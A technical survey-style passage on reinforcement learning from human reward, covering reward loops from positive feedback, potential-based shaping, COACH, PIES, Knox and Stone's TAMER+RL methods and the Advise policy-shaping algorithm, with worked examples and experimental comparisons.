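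Other designers had already used lower discount factors for human reward. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, point out that Cobot used 0.7 and Sophie 0.75, whereas the factors for coded task rewards are rarely below 0.9. They argue that a low factor suits human reward because people praise freely. In one of their experiments, 86.6 percent of trainers gave rewards that created a "positive circuit", a loop of actions whose rewards have a positive total. An agent that gives future reward a high weight may repeat such a loop instead of going to the goal, while a TAMER agent never adds up the rewards along it.

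The drawback is more work for the trainer, who has to teach the right action for each kind of situation and cannot simply reward the goal. If something later blocks the route, the agent cannot plan another route, because Ĥ contains no goal to plan from.

Because each signal changes Ĥ directly, a key press can affect the agent's next choice. In mountain car, the car is still in nearly the same position a few time steps after a mistake, so if the trainer disapproves of accelerating left, the agent can stop doing so almost at once. In Tetris the effect comes a move later, because the agent has already chosen where to put the next piece while the trainer is judging the last one. Knox and Stone acknowledge that the agent may therefore repeat an unwanted move once before the punishment takes effect.

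In both tasks the trainer must see the agent act before judging it, and punishing one action helps with the next only if the model treats the two as similar. An agent walking towards a cliff may turn back after a few presses, because each step towards the edge is much like the last. Sophie, carrying eggs to the oven, would be harder to stop, because disapproval of the turn teaches the model little about putting the eggs down.

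## When added reward changes what the agent learns to do

An agent that adds human reward to its task reward learns the policy that maximises their sum, which may not be the policy that does the task best. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm met this problem in 1998 when they trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), use this case to introduce a theorem about which rewards can be added without changing the optimal policy.

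### A loop that earns more than the goal

A corridor of three squares is enough to reproduce the problem. The agent starts on the first square, and the goal is on the third. Reaching the goal earns a task reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step earns 0. A trainer adds +1 for each step towards the goal and adds nothing for a step away from it. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

If the agent walks straight to the goal, its first step earns 1 and its second earns 2, so the return is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. If it steps forward and back forever, it earns 1 on every second step:

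1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

The best policy for these rewards never reaches the goal. More training will not help, because an agent that loops has learned correctly from the rewards it received. The designer could raise the reward for the goal, but it would have to exceed about 3.7. If the trainer sent +2 instead of +1, that minimum would double.

### Potential-based shaping and its proof

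Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that cannot cause this. The designer gives each state s a score φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the task reward plus

F(s, s′) = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

The theorem is that the same policies are optimal with and without the added reward, whatever the scores are.

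The proof adds up the extra rewards along the agent's path. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, they contribute this much to its return:

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γφ(s₁) and the second contributes −γφ(s₁), so these cancel. The potential of s₂ cancels between the second and third brackets, and so on down the line, like the sections of a telescope sliding into each other. After n steps, only the two ends are left:

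γⁿφ(sₙ) − φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as n grows. That leaves −φ(s₀), which depends only on the agent's starting state. Every policy's return from that state changes by the same amount, so the policies' ranking stays the same. For this reason, as Klassen notes, the method also preserves nearly optimal policies.

In the corridor, suppose the middle square has a potential of 1 and the other two have 0.

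| Step | Trainer's reward | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | +1 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = +0.9 |
| Middle back to start | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Middle to goal | +1 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 |

A round trip now earns 0.9 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0. Walking to the goal earns 0.9 + 0.9 × (1 − 1) = 0.9, the same as with the task reward alone, so the round trip no longer has an advantage.

The ideal potential of a state is the return that the best policy would earn from there, which is 0.9 for the start and 1 for the middle. With these potentials, both steps towards the goal earn a total of 0 and the step back earns −0.19, so the agent could recognize the mistake from a single reward. Calculating the ideal potential requires solving the task first, but an estimate can still help. In a grid where each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8, Ng and colleagues used the negative of the distance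 to the goal divided by 0.8. They report that such potentials can shorten learning substantially.

### What the guarantee depends on

The cancellation works only if F uses the agent's discount factor and each state's potential is fixed. When γ is 1, discounting does not shrink the last term, so the theorem also requires every policy to eventually reach a final state that has zero potential and gives no further reward.

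Most experiments run in episodes that end after finitely many steps, so the last term matters even if γ is below 1. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example where an agent chooses between two final states. One has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The shaped rewards for entering them are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the state with no task reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends prevents this, provided it is also done when the episode ends only because time has run out.

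Ng and colleagues also proved that someone who knows nothing about the task's transitions and rewards cannot safely add any other kind of reward, except to rescale the task reward by a positive factor. Another kind may be harmless in a particular task, but showing this requires knowledge of that task.

The theorem holds whether or not the designer wrote the task reward well. A trainer who wants to correct a bad task reward needs to change the optimal policy, and potential-based reward cannot do that. For example, if a cleaning robot earns task reward for a route that damages the carpet, adding potential-based reward cannot make it give up that route for good.

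### Shaping as a set of starting values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a designer can get the same effect without adding any reward. Take two Q-learning agents. The first receives potential-based rewards. The second receives only task reward, but starts with φ(s) added to all its Q-values in each state s. When both go through the same experience, their errors are

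First agent: r + γφ(s′) − φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Second agent: r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + φ(s)]

Since φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, it can move outside the maximum, which makes the two lines equal. Both agents therefore make the same correction, and the second agent's Q-values stay φ(s) above the first's. Greedy, ε-greedy and softmax choice rules depend only on the differences between a state's Q-values, so the two agents choose actions with the same probabilities.

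A fixed potential therefore changes only the values the agent starts with. Wiewiora advises designers to set those values directly when the states are discrete, and warns that a poor potential can slow learning. If the starting values are too low, the agent may take exponentially long to first reach the goal.

Two extensions bring the method closer to what a trainer might want to express. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003) let the potential depend on the action as well as the state, so the added reward is γφ(s′, a′) − φ(s, a). Summing the added rewards along the path then leaves −φ(s, a), which differs between actions and can change their ranking. The agent has to correct for this by choosing the action with the highest Q(s, a) + φ(s, a). Devlin and Kudenko (2012) let the potential change during learning. Their added reward is γφ(s′, t′) − φ(s, t), where the agent visits s at time t and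 s′ at time t′. The terms still cancel if the agent uses the same potential for a state when leaving it as it did on arrival.

### Whether people reward this way

Human reward is rarely potential-based. Under a potential-based reward, the agent loses on leaving a state what it gained by entering, allowing for discounting. People who praise more than they blame, as most of Sophie's players did, do not take enough back. In the corridor, the trainer would have to send −1 for the step onto the goal, and hardly anyone would punish an agent for finishing. The virtual-dog study also found that a trainer's response to a step depends on how the agent behaved earlier. A time-varying potential allows rewards to change, but later rewards must still cancel earlier ones, and trainers have no reason to keep track. A designer can make the added reward potential-based by calculating a potential from the human-reward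 model Ĥ, which Knox and Stone tried as one of their TAMER+RL methods.

The low discount factor that Knox and Stone recommend for human reward is another way to deal with the loops. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, they found that a low factor worked better than a high one in tasks where each episode ends at a goal. They used model-based learning, in which the agent uses a model of what its actions do to work out a policy for the rewards it predicts. In the corridor, walking to the goal is worth more than looping when the discount factor γ is below about 0.78, so Sophie's 0.75 would be just low enough, and Cobot's 0.7 would also work. The threshold depends on the size of the rewards and the length of the route, so no single value is safe for every task.

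A low discount factor also makes the agent short-sighted. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone looked at whether an agent could look further ahead if the task did not end at the goal. Suppose that reaching the goal in the corridor returns the agent to the start, and the rewards continue. Repeated trips to the goal are then worth 2.8 / (1 − 0.81), or about 14.7, far more than the 5.26 from stepping back and forth. The agent no longer has a reason to avoid the goal, because reaching it doesn't end the praise.

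This remedy depends on how the agent calculates its values. Knox and Stone compared an algorithm called VI-TAMER, which updates every state in each sweep, with agents that mostly update states near their current one. The positive bias caused trouble for these local updates even in tasks that never end. Such an agent can find a rewarding loop nearby before it has learned what lies beyond the loop. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that planning with human reward also requires a model of the environment and special treatment of endings.

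An agent avoids this problem if it treats human feedback as something other than reward. MacGlashan and colleagues cite *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments: Reinforcement or Communication?* (Ho, Littman, Cushman and Austerweil, 2015) and Knox's doctoral thesis as evidence that agents often fall into reward cycles when they treat people's feedback as reward to maximize. If the feedback is communication, +1 means that one particular action was good. The trainer in the corridor would then have said twice that stepping forward was good, without intending to reward the agent for doing it forever.

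### COACH: feedback compared with current behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning method on this view. They call it COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. COACH assumes that a trainer judges an action against what the agent usually does, which corresponds to a quantity called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and then following the agent's current policy, and V(s) is the return from following that policy from state s onward. A positive advantage means the action was better than the agent's usual behaviour in that state.

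Suppose such a trainer watches an agent choose among three actions that lead to returns of 0, 5 and 10. While the agent nearly always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about 5, so the trainer praises it. Once the agent nearly always takes the best action, the middle one has an advantage of about −5, so the trainer criticizes it. Praise for the best action falls from about 10 to nearly 0 as the agent adopts it. MacGlashan and colleagues note that animal trainers use similar tactics, and tapering the praise saves effort because the trainer doesn't have to decide when training is over.

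COACH stores numbers θ that set the probability π(s, a) of each action, and it adjusts them directly from the trainer's feedback f:

θ ← θ + α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that makes the action more likely. Praise moves θ in that direction, blame moves it the other way, and silence leaves it unchanged. Dividing by π(s, a) corrects for the agent receiving more feedback on actions it takes more often. If the feedback equals the advantage, the method converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. But the trainer cannot see the agent's action probabilities and has to judge them from its behaviour.

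MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with Q-learning and a simplified TAMER in an 8-by-5 grid. The goal gave a reward of +5, and six cells on the direct route gave −1 each. A program played the trainer in three ways, and the researchers ran each combination 99 times.

| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | learned well | could fail to learn | poor at first; reasonable once feedback also reached earlier actions |
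| +1 for each correct action, as well as the task's rewards and penalties | failed, because it avoided finishing | best | nearly as good |
| Advantage of the action | mostly poor; 14% of runs still failing after 100 episodes | 29% of runs never improved | best |

The middle row shows the same failure as the corridor, as Q-learning delays the end of the episode to collect more praise. Each method did best with the kind of feedback it was designed for, so the comparison cannot show which one suits people. This TAMER also added each signal to a running total, whereas Knox and Stone's version moves a prediction towards the signal, so the results may not apply to their version.

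The virtual-dog study is the better evidence about people, and it only partly supports COACH. When a dog that always takes the roundabout route takes it again, the advantage is zero, yet people rated its first step well below zero. Under COACH, the same step should have earned the harshest rating after good behaviour, but people rated it no more harshly than after bad behaviour.

On a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds, COACH learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts. The trainer was one of the researchers and used the tactics that COACH was designed for. COACH learns only from the trainer's feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues expect that it could also use task reward, but they left this for later work, so COACH does not yet solve the problems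 of methods that add the two together.

### Letting the human term decay

A simple fix is to multiply the human reward by a weight that gradually falls to zero. Once the weight reaches zero, the agent learns from task reward alone, and a method such as Q-learning will eventually find the optimal policy if it keeps exploring and updating.

If the trainer's reward disappears after the corridor agent has fully learned the loop, the Q-values take time to recover. They start at 5.26 for stepping from the start to the middle, 4.74 for stepping back and 2 for stepping onto the goal. Stepping forward now earns nothing, but its Q-value stays high because it leads to the middle, where stepping back still has a high Q-value. Even at a learning rate of 1, where each update corrects the whole error, the value of stepping back falls by 19 percent per round trip. Without random exploration, the agent makes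 five more round trips before that value drops below 2 and the agent walks to the goal. At a learning rate of 0.1, this would take far longer.

Decaying the weight on human reward also removes good advice along with bad. If the trainer punished behavior that the task reward ignores, the agent has no lasting incentive to avoid it once the weight reaches zero.

### Turning arbitrary advice into a potential

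Another repair keeps the trainer's reward but changes its form. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, start with any reward function R†, such as +1 for every step right or down in a grid. While the agent learns its task, it also learns a second set of values φ(s, a) from the reward −R†. It uses the changing estimates of φ as a potential that depends on action and time.

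The minus sign makes the conversion work. Once the second set of values has settled, it satisfies, on average,

φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γφ(s′, a′)

Rearranged, this gives γφ(s′, a′) − φ(s, a) = R†(s, a). The left side is the potential-based reward, so on average the agent receives the reward the trainer intended.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the conversion in a 20-by-20 grid, with the start and goal in opposite corners. When they directly added the reward for moving right or down, the agent got worse over the 100 episodes as it discovered a reward cycle. With the converted reward, it learned much faster than an agent without advice. They also tested cart-pole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 10,000 steps. In the last tenth of training, agents with converted advice balanced the pole for 9,982 steps on average, compared with 9,511 for direct addition and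 5,115 without advice. Direct addition did well here because cart-pole requires the agent to keep collecting reward for as long as possible.

However, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, showed in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) that the guarantee was wrong. An action-dependent potential shifts the Q-values by −φ(s, a), and the agent has to undo this shift when it chooses an action. The original proof used the starting value of φ, which is zero, so there appeared to be nothing to undo. But at each later step the shift depends on the current value of φ, which is no longer zero. The two aims were also hard to reconcile, because once the converted reward matches the trainer's reward on average, it gives the agent the same incentives, including any incentive to loop.

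Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the flaw in a 2-by-2 grid, with advice that rewarded moving away from the goal. The agent with converted advice never settled on the optimal policy, even when they increased exploration. Adding the current φ(s, a) back each time the agent chose an action fixed this, but the corrected agent learned more slowly than plain SARSA even when the advice was good. In their explanation, good advice makes φ more and more negative, so the correction discourages the actions that the advice recommends.

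Behboudian and colleagues propose instead to leave the reward unchanged. Their method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), learns Q-values from task reward only and keeps the values learned from advice, φ, in a separate table. The agent chooses the action with the highest Q(s, a) − ξφ(s, a), where the weight ξ falls from 1 to 0 over a set number of episodes. Bad advice can mislead the agent for a while, but it never enters the Q-values. PIES found the optimal policy in the small grid despite bad advice, and with good advice it learned faster than SARSA in both the large grid and cart-pole. But Behboudian and colleagues tuned the decay to the quality of the advice. In the small grid, the weight reached zero after 5 episodes for bad advice and after 50 for good advice. A designer could not make that choice without knowing in advance which kind of advice the trainer would give.

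## Reward shaping compared with other uses of human feedback

Knox and Stone had already tested the idea behind PIES in 2010, as one of eight ways to combine the human-reward model Ĥ with task reward. Reward shaping was another of the eight, so their experiments compare it directly with the alternatives.

A person first trained a TAMER agent and then left, after which Ĥ stayed fixed. A new agent then learned from task reward by SARSA(λ), with help from Ĥ. Knox and Stone judged the results by task reward alone, and they wanted the influence of Ĥ to fade so that the trainer's mistakes would not last.

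### Eight ways to use a model of approval

The methods change the reward, the Q-function or the choice of action. In this table, β and c are weights that the designer sets.

| What changes | Method | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Reward shaping | R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + βĤ(s, a) |
| Reward | Potential built from Ĥ | Add c[φ(s) − φ(previous state)] to the reward, where φ(s) is the highest Ĥ(s, a) in state s |
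| Q-function | Extra feature | Give Ĥ(s, a) to the Q-function as one more input |
| Q-function | Starting values | Train Q to match cĤ(s, a) before learning begins |
| Q-function | Q augmentation | Use Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a) in place of Q(s, a), both to choose and to learn |
| Choice of action | Extra action | Add the option "do what the TAMER agent would do" |
| Choice of action | Action biasing | Choose the action with the highest Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a), but learn with Q alone |
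| Choice of action | Control sharing | With probability β, take the action with the highest Ĥ(s, a); otherwise choose as usual |

In reward shaping, action biasing and control sharing, β shrinks by 2 percent after each episode, so it halves about every 34 episodes. In control sharing, β starts at 1, which gives Ĥ full control.

Knox and Stone's reward shaping is close to Thomaz and Breazeal's method, but it adds the approval that Ĥ predicts to the agent's reward instead of the trainer's actual messages. The prediction is available at every step, even after the trainer has left, so the agent does not unlearn a lesson when the trainer is silent.

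An example with invented numbers shows how reward shaping differs from action biasing. Suppose the mountain car can accelerate left, with a Q-value of −100, or right, with a Q-value of −98. Ĥ, the model of the trainer's reward, predicts +1 for left and −0.5 for right, and β is 10. With action biasing, the agent compares −100 + 10 = −90 with −98 − 5 = −103 and goes left. It then updates the Q-value of going left using the task reward of −1, without adding Ĥ's prediction to that reward.

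With reward shaping, the agent compares the Q-values of going left (−100) and right (−98), and goes right. Ĥ has an effect only after this choice, when it changes the reward from −1 to −6. If the next action has a Q-value of −97, the discount factor is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, the Q-value of going right falls from −98 to −98.5, which is still higher than that of going left. If nothing else changes, the agent has to go right five times in all before left has the higher Q-value.

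Q augmentation makes the same choice as action biasing, but Ĥ also enters the error that the agent learns from:

r + γ[Q(s′, a′) + βĤ(s′, a′)] − [Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a)]

With this method, an agent that keeps a separate Q-value for each action in each state learns as if βĤ had been added to its initial Q-values, as in Wiewiora's result on starting values. Task reward can eventually correct these values, so β does not need to decay. Knox and Stone later pointed out that the method is nearly equivalent to the action-dependent potential of Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan.

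### The first test, in mountain car

For the 2010 test, Knox and Stone used two models from the 19 people who had trained mountain-car agents. One came from a trainer whose agent performed near the middle of the group, and the other from the trainer whose agent performed best. They ran each method at least 30 times with each model, for 500 episodes per run. If a method had a weight to set, they tried four to six powers of ten and reported the one with which the agent collected the most reward.

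Reward shaping collected more task reward over the 500 episodes than SARSA(λ) alone, with either model. Action biasing collected the most, followed by control sharing, and Q augmentation also collected more than SARSA(λ) alone. In the last 100 episodes, action biasing roughly tied with the other leading methods, so its main advantage was reaching that level of performance sooner.

The quality of the trainer affected how much combining TAMER with SARSA(λ) could help. With the typical trainer's model, several methods beat both SARSA(λ) and a TAMER agent that only followed the model. The best trainer's model was so good that only action biasing and control sharing collected more reward over the whole run than following it alone.

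Knox and Stone also checked whether SARSA(λ) would catch up if it had more time. After 900 episodes it averaged about 99 or 103 steps to the goal, depending on its starting Q-values. Nearly all the methods that had beaten it after 500 episodes still did better than that. Within the time they allowed, human feedback therefore improved the final policy in this task as well as the speed of learning.

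The potential built from Ĥ had little effect. Knox and Stone suggest that a trainer's approval ranks the actions within a state but gives little information about which states are better. If a good action is available both near the goal and far from it, the highest predicted approval may be about the same in both places. The potential is then nearly flat, and the added reward is close to zero. Knox and Stone also mention that the trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which does not use information about the value of states.

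Adding Ĥ as an extra feature made learning worse. The agent's Q-function was a weighted sum of features, most of which were active only in a small region of states. The new feature was active everywhere, so each correction to its weight changed the Q-values of all states. Adding an extra action helped a good deal with the best trainer's model but did much worse with the typical one. Setting the starting values from Ĥ helped slightly. All three methods changed the Q-function's structure or initial weights, but Knox and Stone kept the other settings they had tuned for the original version, so the methods might have done better with settings of their own.

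### Why the starting Q-values mattered

Knox and Stone ran every method with two sets of starting Q-values. In the optimistic set, all Q-values began at 0, which is higher than any policy can achieve because every step gives a reward of −1. In the pessimistic set, they began at about −120, roughly the total reward a good policy receives from an unfavourable position. SARSA(λ) on its own collected more reward over the 500 episodes with the optimistic values, but nearly every combination with Ĥ did better with the pessimistic ones.

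Starting Q-values at 0 works for an agent learning alone because it drives exploration. Each action the agent tries turns out worse than expected, so its Q-value drops and an untried action looks better. A trainer's guidance interferes with this. Suppose the trainer's preferred action in some state leads to the goal in 80 steps. As the agent keeps taking it, the action's Q-value falls from 0 towards −80, while the actions the trainer disapproves of stay at 0 because the agent has not tried them. The recommended action therefore looks worse by comparison the more closely the agent follows the trainer, and the agent can learn that the other actions are overrated only by taking them.

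If the Q-values start at −120, the same experience has the opposite effect. Once value has spread back from the goal, the recommended action's Q-value rises towards −80, while those of the untried actions stay at −120. The agent's own Q-values then favour the trainer's advice, even after β has decayed. If the advice is bad and leads to a 200-step trip, the recommended action's Q-value falls below −120 and the agent tries another action.

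With optimistic starting values, reward shaping was the only method that consistently ended with a better policy than SARSA(λ). A designer who cannot choose those values might therefore prefer it, even though action biasing did best overall. Choosing pessimistic values requires some knowledge of how much reward a good policy gets, which Knox and Stone had from earlier work on the task.

### The second test, with cart pole added

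The results came from one task, and Knox and Stone had reported each method only at its best weight. They addressed both problems in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (2012). They took the four methods that had done well, gave them the names used here, and tested them on mountain car and on cart pole, where the agent earns +1 for each step that it keeps the pole close to upright.

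Full success meant meeting four criteria: outperforming SARSA(λ) alone and a TAMER agent alone, each over the whole run and at the end of it.

| Method | Mountain car | Cart pole |
|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | met all four | met all four |
| Control sharing | met all four | met all four |
| Q augmentation | beat SARSA(λ) throughout, and TAMER at the end | met all four, but well behind the leaders |
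| Reward shaping | beat SARSA(λ) throughout, and TAMER at the end | no significant difference from SARSA(λ) |

The cart-pole result for reward shaping is for the best weight that Knox and Stone tried. A designer with a new task would not know the best weight in advance, so performance at other weights matters too. Knox and Stone also compared the methods by how badly each did at its worst weight, how many weights helped, and whether any weight worked in both tasks. Action biasing and control sharing again did best, followed by Q augmentation and then reward shaping.

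Knox and Stone explain the ranking by how each method uses Ĥ. Action biasing and control sharing use it only to choose actions, so the trainer guides exploration and the agent still learns accurate values from the results. Reward shaping distorts the values and affects exploration only through them. Q augmentation influences the choice of action directly but also distorts the values, and it ranked in between. Knox and Stone conclude that a method does better the more directly it affects the choice of action and the less it interferes with learning.

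The explanation fits the results, but it rests on four methods and two small tasks. Mountain car has only two state variables, position and velocity, and three actions. One of the researchers trained the cart-pole model, so that result doesn't show what an ordinary trainer could achieve. Knox and Stone mention one outside confirmation, by Sridharan, who found that action biasing improved learning in a simulated soccer exercise with three players against two.

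Reward shaping can also work in cart pole, where Harutyunyan and colleagues' agents did well with advice added directly to the reward. Their advice was a fixed rule, whereas Knox and Stone used a model of one person's approval with a decaying weight. The difference in results suggests that the source and strength of the added reward can matter as much as where it enters the learning algorithm.

Another weakness of the comparison with SARSA(λ) is that the 500 episodes of mountain car and the 150 of cart pole don't include the episodes in which a person trained the model. Trainers in the original mountain-car study had 20 episodes per agent. That is only 4 percent of a 500-episode run, so it hardly matters for performance at the end, but it is a large head start in the first few dozen episodes, where much of the advantage appears. The comparison among the four methods is unaffected because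 all of them used the same models.

### Training while the agent learns

In the sequential procedure, the trainer cannot respond to mistakes that appear once the agent is learning from task reward. Knox and Stone wanted the trainer to be able to step in at any time. In their simultaneous TAMER+RL, the agent updates Ĥ and its Q-values at the same time.

A weight that shrinks after every episode no longer works, because it would already be small when a trainer arrived at episode 60. The trainer may also have taught the agent about only some of the states. Knox and Stone therefore made the weight β depend on how recently the trainer had trained the agent in similar states.

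They cover the space of states with overlapping features, each of which is most active near its own centre. For each feature, the agent keeps a trace between 0 and 1. While the person is training, each trace rises by 0.2 times the feature's current activity, up to the limit of 1. At other times, all the traces decay a little at every step. The weight is then

β = c × (e₁f₁ + e₂f₂ + …) / (f₁ + f₂ + …)

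where f is the activity of each feature, e is its trace and c is the largest weight allowed. The fraction is an average of the traces in which the most active features count most.

For action biasing in mountain car, c was 100. Suppose the car is in a position where two features are active, at 0.8 and 0.2, and recent training has left their traces at 1 and 0.5. The weighted average of the traces is 0.9, so β is 90 and the trainer's model has a strong influence. On a part of the hill that the trainer has barely covered, the average might be 0.05, so β is only 5 and the agent relies mostly on its own Q-values. When the trainer stops, β fades everywhere and the agent goes back to learning from task reward alone.

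*Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car* (Knox, Setapen and Stone, 2011) compares reward shaping with action biasing, using an earlier version of this weighting. Two of the researchers trained agents in 120 sessions of ten episodes each, beginning at the start of learning, after 20 episodes or after 60. Action biasing improved performance quickly, and the agents trained with it went on to average between 98 and 104 steps to the goal over 500 episodes. The agents trained with reward shaping averaged between 131 and 162 steps, generally worse than SARSA(λ) alone.

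Reward shaping did help at first. Within 50 episodes of the end of training, however, performance collapsed, and it took about 100 episodes to recover. Knox and colleagues trace this to discounting. When the agent learns from the sum of task reward and Ĥ, its Q-value is also a sum of two parts:

Q = (future task reward) + (future predicted approval)

The second part builds up gradually as value spreads backwards. Early on, it contains little more than the trainer's opinion of the next action, which is useful. Later, it contains all the approval the agent can collect over the rest of the episode, so the agent can gain by delaying, as in the corridor. Knox and colleagues multiplied Ĥ by 10 at full strength, so a predicted approval of only 0.1 cancelled the penalty for a step.

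Setting the discount factor to 0 for approval, but not for task reward, removes the problem. The second part is then just Ĥ(s, a), and the agent chooses the action with the highest sum of Q(s, a) and Ĥ(s, a), which is action biasing. The sudden collapse is better evidence for this account than the ranking of methods is, because its timing fits the gradual spread of value.

Action biasing also worked with flawed models. Some of the trainers' models would have made the car loop forever from certain starting positions if a TAMER agent had followed them alone. Agents that used action biasing to combine such a model with task reward averaged 99 to 103 steps, about the same as agents whose models didn't have this flaw.

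In 2012 Knox and Stone tested action biasing and control sharing in the simultaneous arrangement, on mountain car and cart pole. One of them trained the agents, either from the first episode or after the agent had learned alone for 20 episodes of mountain car or 25 of cart pole. A session took about 8 minutes in mountain car and 15 in cart pole, and each run needed its own session, so they had time for only three runs per condition. This time the results included the training episodes.

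Both methods beat SARSA(λ) in both tasks. Control sharing in cart pole with late training had the smallest relative gain, but still collected almost twice as much reward as SARSA(λ). Knox and Stone say that three runs are too few for statistical significance, but the direction of the difference was the same in every condition.

Training from the beginning brought more reward over the whole run than training that started later. Knox and Stone also asked whether an agent should keep what it has already learned when a trainer arrives. They left out the late-trained agents' first 20 or 25 episodes and compared the rest with an equal number of episodes from agents trained from the start. The agents with earlier experience did better in three of the four comparisons and about equally well in the other, even though they had received fewer episodes of training. Knox and Stone call the benefit conclusive,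 which is too strong for three runs per condition.

Control sharing switches abruptly between the trainer's model and the agent's own policy, so the agent can take good and bad actions in quick succession, and a trainer who is watching may struggle to judge them. Action biasing shifts behaviour gradually, because a strong preference in the Q-values can outweigh a mild one in Ĥ.

### Policy shaping: feedback as evidence about the best action

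Even in action biasing, the designer has to decide how many points of return a trainer's approval is worth. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) introduced a method called Advise that avoids this conversion. Advise treats each signal as a label, "right" or "wrong", and calculates the probability that the labelled action is the best.

The calculation needs one number from the designer, the consistency C, which is the probability that a label is correct. Let Δ be the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels that an action has received in a state. Considered by itself, the action is optimal with probability

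Cᐞ / [Cᐞ + (1 − C)ᐞ], where the raised ᐞ stands for Δ

With C at 0.8, one "right" label gives a probability of 0.8, and two give 0.94. An action with no labels, or with equal numbers of "right" and "wrong" labels, gets 0.5.

Griffith and colleagues then assume that the trainer has one best action in mind for each state, so a label for one action is also evidence about the others. The probability of each action given the feedback is then proportional to (C/(1 − C))^Δ. The agent multiplies this by the action's probability based on its own experience, and rescales the products to add up to 1. The experience-based probabilities come from Bayesian Q-learning, a form of Q-learning that also tracks how uncertain each Q-value is.

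For example, suppose an agent is playing Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a road. The probabilities are invented, and C is 0.8, so C/(1 − C) is 4. The trainer has labelled "forward" as wrong once and "stay" as right once.

| Action | From experience | Δ | Factor from feedback | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.6 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Stay | 0.3 | +1 | 4 | 1.20 | 0.83 |
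| Back | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

Two labels cut the chance of going forward from 60 percent to 10 percent the next time the agent is in this state. More "wrong" labels would reduce it further, but it never reaches zero as long as C is below 1. If C were 0.5, every factor would be 1 and the labels would have no effect. The relative influence of the trainer and experience therefore depends on how much evidence each has supplied, and the designer has no weight to decay.

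Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated teacher on two games, Pac-Man on a 5-by-5 grid and Frogger on a 4-by-4 grid. A person had marked the best action in every state beforehand, and a program used these marks to label the learner's actions, staying silent or making errors at set rates. In the ideal case, the teacher labelled every action correctly. With rare feedback, it labelled a tenth of the actions, all correctly. With unreliable feedback, it labelled every action, but only 55 percent of them correctly. In the moderate case, it labelled half the actions, 80 percent of them correctly.

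The scores below show the reward over 300 episodes relative to Bayesian Q-learning alone. Zero means no improvement, and each cell gives Pac-Man first and Frogger second.

| Method | Ideal | Rare | Unreliable | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 / 0.45 | 0.21 / 0.16 | −0.01 / 0.02 | 0.13 / 0.22 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 / 0.16 | 0.16 / 0.04 | −0.33 / 0.05 | 0.25 / 0.09 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 / 0.11 | 0.14 / 0.03 | −0.47 / 0.00 | 0.17 / 0.05 |
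| Control sharing | 0.34 / 0.07 | 0.01 / 0.02 | −2.87 / −0.32 | −0.18 / 0.01 |

Advise scored highest in six of the eight experiments and action biasing in the other two. Action biasing beat reward shaping in all eight, which agrees with Knox and Stone, though some of the gaps are small. Control sharing came last every time, which does not agree with them.

Control sharing probably ranked differently in the two studies because their set-ups differed. Knox and Stone's agents used a model that generalized across states and was learned from a trainer who was mostly right. Griffith and colleagues stored feedback separately for each action in each state. With feedback stored this way, control sharing lets the feedback alone choose the action, even if the only label in that state is a mistake. Control sharing's ranking seems to depend more on the quality of the feedback than action biasing's does.

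Reward shaping can also trap the agent in loops, a familiar problem. In Frogger, where crossing the road earns a reward of 500, Griffith and colleagues had to limit the reward for a "right" label to 1 because larger values could make the agent circle forever.

The comparison favoured Advise by giving it the true value of C in each case, while the other methods kept the settings that had worked best with ideal feedback. When labels are right only 55 percent of the time, an agent given that figure can safely almost ignore them. In a separate test, Griffith and colleagues gave Advise wrong values of C. Setting C to 0.55 when the true value was 0.8 removed most of the benefit. Setting it to 1.0 sped up learning in these games, but the researchers warn that an overestimate can lead to a worse final policy, especially when feedback is rare.

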